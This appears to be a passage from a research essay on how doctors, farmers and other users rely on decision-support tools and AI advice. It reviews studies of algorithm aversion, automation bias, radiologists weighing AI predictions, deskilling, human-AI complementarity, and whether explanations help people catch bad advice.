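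Farmers may also need a particular program too rarely to keep using it. *In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management*, by McCown, Hochman and Carberry, quotes a farmer who compared such programs to a doctor, whom nobody needs while "travelling well enough". A farmer may have some problem to deal with most of the time, but any one program covers only a small part of the work, so it is rarely needed. The paper suggests that this intermittent need discourages farmers from using such programs at all.

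The cost of learning a program makes this worse. Suppose a grower needs five hours to learn one, at a cost of $450, and then gains $20 each time they use it. They must use it 23 times to recover the cost, which takes more than seven years at three relevant decisions a year. They may well also forget how the program works between seasons.

McCown and colleagues add that farmers soon stop needing simulations as they gain experience. One farmer took part in FARMSCAPE, a project in which scientists ran simulations for farmers and discussed the results with them. Ten years later, he was still using what he had learned about soil water to decide when to plant, without access to the simulator.

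### The Epic sepsis model

A tool's average accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it works in a particular place. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model updates its estimate every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

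In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the scores from Epic's model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The usual measure of accuracy for such models, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. It generated alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

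The alerts were even less useful because doctors had already begun treating many of the patients the model correctly flagged. Of the 6,971 stays with alerts, only 183 involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

Epic's own figures were not necessarily wrong. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that the company had defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes that the Michigan team considered imprecise. Accuracy also varied by hospital, and was lower in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient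 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the range across outside evaluations at 0.47 to 0.83, so in at least one of them the model did slightly worse than chance. Doctors in different hospitals could reasonably have reached opposite conclusions about whether its alerts were worth their attention.

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, including Michigan. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better at every site. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

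Most alerts are still false, because sepsis is uncommon. In the evaluation at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, about 35 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. If staff set the model to catch 60% of cases, it flags 21 of the 35. It correctly leaves 94% of the other 965 patients unflagged, but that still means about 58 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the flagged patients have sepsis. Wong and colleagues also counted individual alerts instead of patients, and found that staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

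At a minute per alert and $90 an hour, finding one such case would cost roughly $32 to $53 in staff time. That money would be well spent if the warning led to earlier treatment that saved a life, but wasted if the doctor already suspected sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing its scores to clinicians. It scored 0.89 overall on the definition of sepsis used to train it, but 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, a common early step when sepsis is possible. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from patients doctors were already worried about. Neither team measured whether the alerts helped patients.

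### A heart-disease calculator that took a minute

If most non-use happened because asking takes too much time and effort, people would use tools that are quick and helpful. The acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument is a good test of this. It used four facts from a patient's history and three from the electrocardiogram to estimate the probability that the heart muscle was short of blood, which helped emergency doctors decide which patients with chest pain to admit to coronary care. McNutt and Selker (1988) note in *How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument Reduce Unnecessary Coronary Care Unit Admissions?* that the instrument had cut coronary care admissions of patients without the disease by 30% in an earlier trial at several hospitals.

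*Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* (Corey and Merenstein, 1987) describes a trial of the instrument in a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh. In the first phase, the researchers randomly gave doctors either a worksheet for calculating the probability of acute ischemic heart disease or one without the calculation. Staff enrolled only 58 of 462 eligible patients, or 12.6%. The researchers then dropped the consent forms and the randomisation, which they thought were a nuisance to busy staff, and left the worksheets in a convenient dispenser. The calculation took 30 to 60 seconds, but doctors used it for only 2 of the next 71 eligible patients, or 2.8%.

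Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the instrument most. All six said they learned nothing new from it, and none wanted to continue using it. Only one said the time it took was a problem.

By the rule for consultation, the doctors should have kept using the tool if it worked as well as it had in the earlier trial. Corey and Merenstein calculated that the 30% reduction in that trial meant a changed decision for about one in 16 patients with chest pain. At 45 seconds a patient, a doctor would spend 12 minutes using the tool for each changed decision. At $90 an hour, that time costs $18, far less than an unnecessary stay in coronary care.

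The benefit in Pittsburgh is less certain. Among 16 patients whom doctors sent to an intermediate care unit, 71% of those sent without the calculation turned out not to have the disease, compared with none of those sent with it. But in the coronary care unit, the share without the disease was higher with the calculation, though the difference was not statistically significant, and Corey and Merenstein did not claim an overall benefit. The six doctors may have been right that the instrument did little for their own patients.

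Doctors may also have been unable to see the instrument's effect. A doctor who tried it on ten patients would have had about an even chance of seeing no decision change, even if it worked as well as in the original trial. Corey and Merenstein suggest that helpful results were too rare and undramatic for doctors to remember. Its mistakes were easier to notice. It could give the same probability to a patient whose electrocardiogram showed a heart attack and to one with an old, unrelated fault in the heart's electrical system, and doctors who saw this trusted it less afterwards.

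Doctors' confidence that they already know a tool's advice is weak evidence that they do. TCTMD's *Egos and Experience* reports on ePRISM, a later trial of personalised risk estimates for heart patients. Doctors in the trial felt they could judge risk at least as well as the model, but according to an editorial on the trial, the results did not support that belief.

Another possibility is that the doctors had already learned what they could from the instrument. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) describes a trial of the same instrument at a rural hospital, where researchers gave trainee doctors cards with the probabilities in alternate weeks. The cards made no difference. But coronary care admissions had already fallen sharply at least six months earlier, after a conference at which the doctors heard how the instrument worked. The doctors then matched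 its best accuracy whether or not they used it. Because the researchers compared periods before and after the conference, something else at the hospital could have caused the fall, but the pattern is similar to what EPIPRE's ex-users described. Corey and Merenstein had also trained their staff and given them the original studies to read, though they did not test whether this improved the doctors' unaided decisions.

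Doctors do accept some tools of this kind. In *Evaluation of Providers' Assessment of Clinical History When Using the HEART Score*, a survey of 523 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 83.9% said they used the HEART score, a short points system for patients with chest pain. Doctors may overstate their use in a survey, but the gap between 83.9% and 2.8% is large.

### Cheaper and more accurate advice

AI systems that accept questions in ordinary language have made asking much quicker and easier. If the consultation in the 1,000-case example took 30 seconds instead of five minutes, the time would cost 75 cents, well below the $5.50 the advice is worth. The rapid growth in clinicians' use of OpenEvidence is consistent with effort having been an important obstacle.

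General-purpose assistants also weaken the argument from intermittent need. A farmer who wants advice on spraying three times a year, on tax once a year and on a sick ewe now and then can ask the same system about all three, and only has to learn how to use it once.

Greater accuracy has a more limited effect, because advice is worth no more than the cost of the mistakes it prevents. The user in the example gets 200 cases wrong without the tool, so even a perfect tool would be worth at most $10 a case. The grower who is 20% away from the best dose still cannot gain more than $8 per hectare. Better AI will add the most value where people often make costly mistakes.

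As advice becomes easier to get, checking it becomes a larger share of the work of using it. Suppose a four-minute check costs $6 and reveals any error. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, checking every answer is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $60. At a 2% error rate, the threshold rises to $300. So it may be reasonable for people to accept an accurate tool's answers on small matters without checking, but it would be unreasonable for a doctor to do so when prescribing a dangerous drug.

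To make this calculation, users need to know how often the tool is wrong on cases like theirs. The new sepsis model was noticeably less accurate at Michigan than at Emory, even after each had tuned it on local records. A hospital can measure the error rate by comparing thousands of predictions with its patients' outcomes, but a single doctor or farmer sees too few cases to do so.

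## How people weigh advice they have seen

Someone who has read a tool's advice still has to decide how much weight to give it relative to their own opinion. Researchers have mostly studied underreliance and overreliance separately, but the same person can make both errors on the same day.

### Statistical rules and the broken leg

A statistical rule gives each fact about a case a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, a university might predict applicants' grades from their test scores and school marks, using weights calculated from data on past students. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared such rules with human forecasters and found that the rules did better at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations.

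Later research mostly supported this, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion*. Robyn Dawes gathered evidence that simple linear models beat experts at diagnosing patients and predicting graduate students' success. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found rules about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In many of those studies the experts did about as well as the rule, but they seldom did much better. One advantage of a rule is that it gives the same answer to the same facts every time, whereas tiredness or one vivid detail may sway a person's judgment.

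Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overriding a rule. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The colleague should ignore the formula, because the broken leg will keep the professor at home and such injuries are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula.

The broken-leg argument is sound, but it justifies few overrides. Suppose a rule gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. An expert who knows a decisive fact in 10 of the cases it gets wrong, and overrides only those, raises the score to 910. But suppose the expert also wrongly believes they have such a fact in 90 ordinary cases, of which the rule has 81 right. Overriding those too corrects 9 mistakes but introduces 81, so the score falls to 838. Overriding a yes-or-no answer helps only when the rule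 is more likely than not to be wrong in that case, so an expert needs strong evidence to override a rule that is right nine times out of ten.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with about 2,400 participants to learn why people reject rules that outperform them. In the first, participants played business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and interview quality to predict how past applicants had ranked among their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

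Some participants practised on 15 applicants and saw how far off their own forecasts were. Others saw the model's errors, both sets of errors, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five points of the truth.

The model was more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts missed by 22 points on average, against 27 for theirs, and using it would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. They also had less confidence in it, rating it about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among participants who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors did not reliably reduce people's confidence in themselves.

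It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and it then missed by more than 20 points. Their mistake was to keep trusting a worse forecaster. Even that is partly excusable in the first experiment, because 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts had done at least as well as the model during practice.

It is harder to justify in another task, where participants ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. In the larger of two experiments with this task, about 90% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts. The smaller experiment found the same pattern, but the difference among people who had seen the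 model do better could have been due to chance. Pride in one's own forecasts can't fully explain the reluctance, because the same thing happened when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

People object less to an imperfect model if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average. When participants had to accept all of its forecasts or none, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it.

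The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% chose it when they could not change its forecasts. That rose to 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 71% with a limit of 5 points, and 68% with a limit of 2. Those with the 2-point limit adjusted the forecasts by 1.3 points on average, so they stayed very close to the model's forecasts, and they made smaller errors than the group that could not make changes.

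Larger corrections reduced accuracy more. In the air passenger task, people who could change half of the model's forecasts by any amount chose to use the model more often than people who could not change its forecasts (77% against 47%), but they were no more accurate.

These experiments are weaker evidence about everyday reliance than their fame suggests. Participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model for a whole series of forecasts, which is closer to adopting a tool than to weighing its advice on a case. A doctor, by contrast, can usually see each recommendation before deciding whether to accept it. One group in the school experiment also saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 points on average, compared with almost 19 for people who forecast without seeing it, and they made smaller errors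 than the group that had to choose in advance. People who would refuse to hand their decisions over to a model may still make good use of its advice when they can see it.

### Algorithm appreciation

People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. All then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses.

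The weight of advice (how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice) was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm versus 0.21 for people) and how someone would rate a potential date (0.38 versus 0.26). When the team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

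People who appreciate algorithms in this way can still rely on them too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 earlier guesses, whereas the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the person's and almost all the way to the algorithm's. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they underused both, and underused the algorithm more.

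Two differences in study design explain most of the conflict between these results and algorithm aversion. The first is whether participants compare the algorithm with another person or with themselves. People tend to give anyone's advice less weight than their own opinion, and typically move only about a third of the way towards it. When Logg and colleagues repeated the air passenger task without showing how the model had performed, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment.

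The other difference is that Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts also tended to favour the model or split about evenly. People seem to start out fairly well disposed towards algorithms and become less so once they have seen one err. At work this can happen quickly if users learn the outcome soon after the advice, but somebody making ten-year forecasts may never find out how good the algorithm was.

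Expertise also affects how people weigh advice. Logg and colleagues gave 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same photograph and three forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and among participants who had the algorithm's advice, the professionals forecast less accurately than the public.

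It is clearer that the experts discounted the advice than that doing so made them less accurate, because the accuracy scores depend on only three events. For one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. One did so on December 29, so an expert who ignored that advice did well. Experts should also usually change their estimates less than novices do, because their first estimates are more reliable.

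Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people prefer AI to humans when they think AI is more capable at the task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, the team pooled more than 160 studies of attitudes to AI, with over 80,000 participants, and found the expected pattern. For instance, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when a painting was made. Jackson Lu, one of the team, explained in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer a human if either condition fails.

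In a second review, covering 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. It varied with the subject and with what the experimenters called the AI. If responses are normally distributed, the average response to AI falls at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the alternative. Because the average is small and the results vary so much, it is of little help in predicting what a particular doctor or farmer will do. Both reviews also concern what people prefer, and someone may prefer AI to a human adviser but still misjudge which of its answers to accept.

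### Radiologists and a second reading of the same X-ray

The most detailed evidence on how experts combine AI advice with their own judgement comes from radiology. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. They gave the probability of each abnormality on a sliding scale and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

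The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave the probability of each abnormality but had no access to the clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

Chest X-rays often have no definitive answer to check against, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case. An abnormality counted as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with that panel.

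The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve, the measure used for the Epic sepsis model, was 0.85. An ideal combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. Having the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. This supports the broken-leg argument, because the history gave the radiologists useful information that the AI lacked.

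On average, the gains and losses from the AI cancelled out. The AI helped when its prediction ruled out an abnormality with high confidence, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information should never hurt someone who weighs it correctly, because at worst it is useless.

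To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' final probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, or odds of 1 to 9, and the AI gives a particular patient a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI's reading has multiplied the odds by six. A radiologist had put this patient's chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's evidence were entirely separate from the radiologist's, an ideal reasoner would multiply those odds by six as well, which gives 3 to 2, or 60%.

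But the AI and the radiologist looked at the same X-ray. If both reacted to the same faint shadow, the AI's figure may add nothing, and the radiologist should stay at 20%. If the AI usually gives such patients more than 40%, its figure is a reason to go below 20%.

The formula that best fitted the radiologists' answers was roughly:

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's evidence, treated as separate)^0.26

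An ideal reasoner would use 1 for both powers and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The radiologists departed from this in two ways. The power of 0.26 means that they gave the AI's evidence much too little weight, so that a sixfold increase in the odds counted as an increase of only 1.6 times. They also treated the evidence as if it were independent of their own. In the example, the radiologist would move from 20% to 32%. (The power of 0.88 accounts for a small part of this, because it pulls the radiologist's own opinion slightly towards 50%.)

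These two habits can lead the same radiologist to rely on the AI too little for one patient and too much for the next. The table applies the formula to two invented patients, again on the assumption that 10% of all patients have the condition. The AI detected only things that are new to the radiologist in patient A, and only things the radiologist already knew in patient B.

| | Radiologist alone | AI | Radiologist after seeing the AI | Correct combination |
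|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient A | 50% | 3% | 42% | 22% |
| Patient B | 20% | 40% | 32% | 20% |

Suppose the radiologist orders a follow-up scan whenever the probability is above 30%. Both patients get unnecessary scans, patient A because the radiologist did not move far enough towards the AI, and patient B because the radiologist moved towards it at all. Telling the radiologist to trust the AI more would help with patient A but make the error with patient B worse, since giving the AI's evidence full weight would raise patient B's probability to 64%.

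The experimental results fit this account. The AI brought radiologists' probabilities 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict in cases where the formula implied they would move in the right direction without overshooting. It moved their probabilities 4.2 points further from the verdict in cases where the formula implied they would move in the wrong direction.

Caution alone cannot explain the results. Radiologists who were protecting themselves might have raised their estimates when the AI predicted a problem but refused to lower them when it did not, which would explain patient B. But on average, the radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. Lack of effort was not the cause either. They spent about 4% longer on each case when they had the AI's predictions, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant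 difference.

The formula describes the radiologists as a group. Individuals differed, and 48% did better on average with the AI. The radiologists were also using an unfamiliar tool and were not told whether their answers were right. Radiologists who used the same system for years might learn which of its predictions added to what they already knew, if they found out the correct diagnosis often enough.

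Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how the radiologists they observed combined the evidence, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

### Accepting advice without checking it

The radiologists examined the X-rays and then combined the evidence badly. People may also stop examining the evidence at all. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of checking for oneself. (Agarwal and colleagues use the term more broadly, for giving the AI too much weight for any reason.)

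A better tool can make people more likely to accept its advice automatically. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 job applications each to assess, with recommendations from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time and effort on the applications and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. They also assessed applicants more accurately than recruiters with the stronger AI, and they improved as they learned to work with their AI.

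As the earlier calculation showed, it can be sensible to check a more accurate tool less often. This becomes a problem when an employer relies on the human check to catch errors, or when users become so inattentive that they lose more than they gain from the better tool, as the recruiters did.

Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent people from following wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a version of ChatGPT. The group that received sound advice throughout scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while the group that received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

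That gap is only a rough measure of overreliance, because both groups had AI advice and part of the difference may come from the help the first group received in the three cases where the second group got errors. To separate this help from the harm done by bad advice, the trial would have needed a third group that worked without AI. A tool that is wrong half the time is also far worse than one doctors would choose to use. Still, the trained doctors had three chances to notice serious errors in a short session, and they did not catch enough to match the other group.

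### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

A doctor who stops checking may gradually become less able to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. Four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

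Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had left the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

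Critics pointed out that other things could have changed between the two periods. The researchers had not randomly assigned doctors to use AI, and although they adjusted for some differences between patients, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Doctors in a hurry may miss more adenomas.

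The results with AI give some support to the critics. In the later period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before it arrived. Since these systems usually raise detection, a change in the patients or the workload could have lowered both later figures. But the doctors may also have lost skill, with the AI making up for only part of the loss.

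Even if AI caused the whole decline, three months is a short time for experienced specialists to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A change in attention seems more likely, perhaps because doctors had got used to waiting for the system to mark something. Doctors might recover their concentration after a few days without AI, whereas a lost skill would take retraining. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and then have everyone work without it. Repeating the test later would show whether any decline lasted.

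### Whether the combination beats the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. This average doesn't support the argument, often made for keeping a person in charge, that a person and a tool together will do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity.

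Across the experiments, people working with an AI tended to beat the better of the two alone when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to copy the AI's answers.

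Disagreements between the person and the tool help to explain this. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the tool was right in 160 of the 220 disagreements. To beat it, the user had to spot enough of its 60 errors without rejecting too many of its 160 correct answers. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, so the user has to be better at spotting them. People who know a subject well are probably also better at recognising when the advice is wrong. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance by themselves, so they had little basis for correcting the AI.

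Human-AI combinations showed performance losses on average when the task was to make a decision, and did significantly better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. Someone editing a draft can keep the good parts and rewrite the rest, whereas someone given a yes-or-no recommendation can only accept or reject it.

Comparing staff and software working together with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test. An organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will be more accurate on its own cases, and if it picks the wrong one, it may do worse than it would have with both. But the test is the right one when somebody claims that adding a person makes an accurate tool safer or more reliable, because the person may be making the results worse.

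The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI from 2023 or earlier. Current systems are much more accurate on many tasks, so the unfavourable result should be more common now when the person has only the same information as the AI. People can add most when they have information the AI lacks. The radiologists had clinical histories that the AI didn't, but even an ideal combination of their judgement and the AI's would have raised the score only from 0.85 to 0.88. A more accurate AI, or one given the same histories, could reduce that gain.

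## What explanations do to reliance

Developers have hoped since the 1970s that showing a tool's reasons would help people tell good advice from bad, and researchers often blame poor explanations when a program goes unused. A good explanation should help users accept sound advice they would otherwise reject, and reject bad advice they would otherwise accept. In most experiments, explanations have done more to persuade people to accept advice than to help them notice when it is bad.

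### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised on severe infections, could explain its questions and conclusions. This ability grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by the project's members, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule MYCIN was currently using, written in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that translating the same rule into English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor.

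*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the finished version worked. The developers built every rule from a library of 60 standard parts, each with a template for translating it into English. As it ran, the program recorded its goals, the rules it tried for each goal, and whether each rule succeeded or failed.

In one sample consultation, the doctor types WHY in response to MYCIN's question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program displays an explanation that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what has already been established: the organism is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and is gram-negative, a class defined by its reaction to a laboratory stain. It then displays the rule it is trying to apply, which states that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,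 there is strong evidence (weighted 0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one goal and shows the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction. If the doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule and the evidence for each possibility. If the doctor asks where the stain result came from, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question. By repeating the two commands, a doctor can follow the reasoning from the facts they entered to the program's main goal.

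These explanations were faithful, meaning they showed the rules that had actually produced the conclusion. They could reveal a fact the doctor had entered wrongly or a rule the doctor knew was false. But they could not show why a rule was true, because the program did not contain the medical mechanisms behind its rules. The developers came to see this as a severe limitation for teaching, since students did not know most of the rules.

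### What doctors said they wanted

The Stanford group expected explanations to make doctors more willing to accept advice, and a survey seemed to support this. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, at 1.42, followed by being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. The physicians did not think a program had to be infallible. They rated never making a wrong diagnosis at −0.45 and never making an error in planning treatment at −0.25. These answers are consistent, because a doctor who can follow a program's reasoning may hope to catch its mistakes.

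More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing. The rest were Stanford doctors who answered a mailed questionnaire, which had a 41% response rate. The sample was probably keener on computers than most doctors, although the ratings of the 15 requirements differed little between subgroups.

A bigger problem is that the physicians were rating imaginary programs, and 46% of them had never used a computer. They gave only 0.35 to a program being easy to learn and use, and 0.26 to not having to type. Yet according to the later review of MYCIN, it failed partly because of the time doctors needed to enter a patient's data. If the ratings had predicted behaviour well, MYCIN should have succeeded, since it met the top requirement better than almost any program of its time. The survey is good evidence that doctors liked the idea of explanations, but it provides little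 evidence about whether explanations would make them use a program.

### What an explanation would have to show

Later systems give other kinds of explanation, which differ in what they would have to show for a user to notice that the advice is wrong.

| Kind of explanation | What the user sees | What would expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | The facts and rules behind the advice | A fact or rule that the user knows is false |
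| Feature importance | The inputs that most influenced a prediction | Heavy weight on something irrelevant, such as a mark outside the lung on a lung scan |
| Examples | Past cases that the model treats as similar | An important difference between those cases and this one |
| Source citation | A link or passage offered as support | A passage that contradicts the answer or does not contain it |
| A language model's written reasoning | An argument for the answer | A false statement, a contradiction or a step that does not follow |

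Feature importance is the most common kind of explanation in experiments and one of the least useful for catching errors, because a model can use sensible features and still be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that praises the special effects but concludes that the film was terrible. A program wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so the explanation looks reassuring, and the user has to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake. A program may also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a user who spots the bad reason may reject the answer.

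A language model's written reasoning looks much like MYCIN's rule trace, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that it is an argument for the answer and not necessarily a description of how the model reached it. When they asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had worked. A false rule in a MYCIN trace showed that the conclusion rested on a mistake, whereas a false sentence in a language model's reasoning might not have influenced the answer. Even a flawless argument might justify an answer that the model reached in some other way.

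### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved performance, but only where the AI alone outperformed both people alone and people working with the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three sets of problems. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations didn't improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

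In the 1,000-case example, the tool is right in 160 of the 220 disagreements and the user is right in the other 60. Suppose an explanation makes the user accept the tool's advice in an extra 10% of each group. The user gains 16 right answers and loses 6, so accuracy rises even though the user is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the tool had been right in only half of the disagreements, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. An experiment with a very accurate tool can therefore make an explanation look informative when it is only persuasive.

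This should make us cautious about even the small benefit reported in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People given an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people given no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given the predictions alone by only 0.09. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with explanations would outscore about 54% of people given only the predictions.

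The added benefit was smaller in the better experiments. It was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Haag also compared feature importance, examples and counterfactuals, which show how the inputs would have to change for the prediction to change. None did significantly better than the others, and counterfactuals had an estimated effect of −0.02. People may still like counterfactuals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts trusted counterfactuals more, understood them better and found them more satisfying than two other kinds of explanation.

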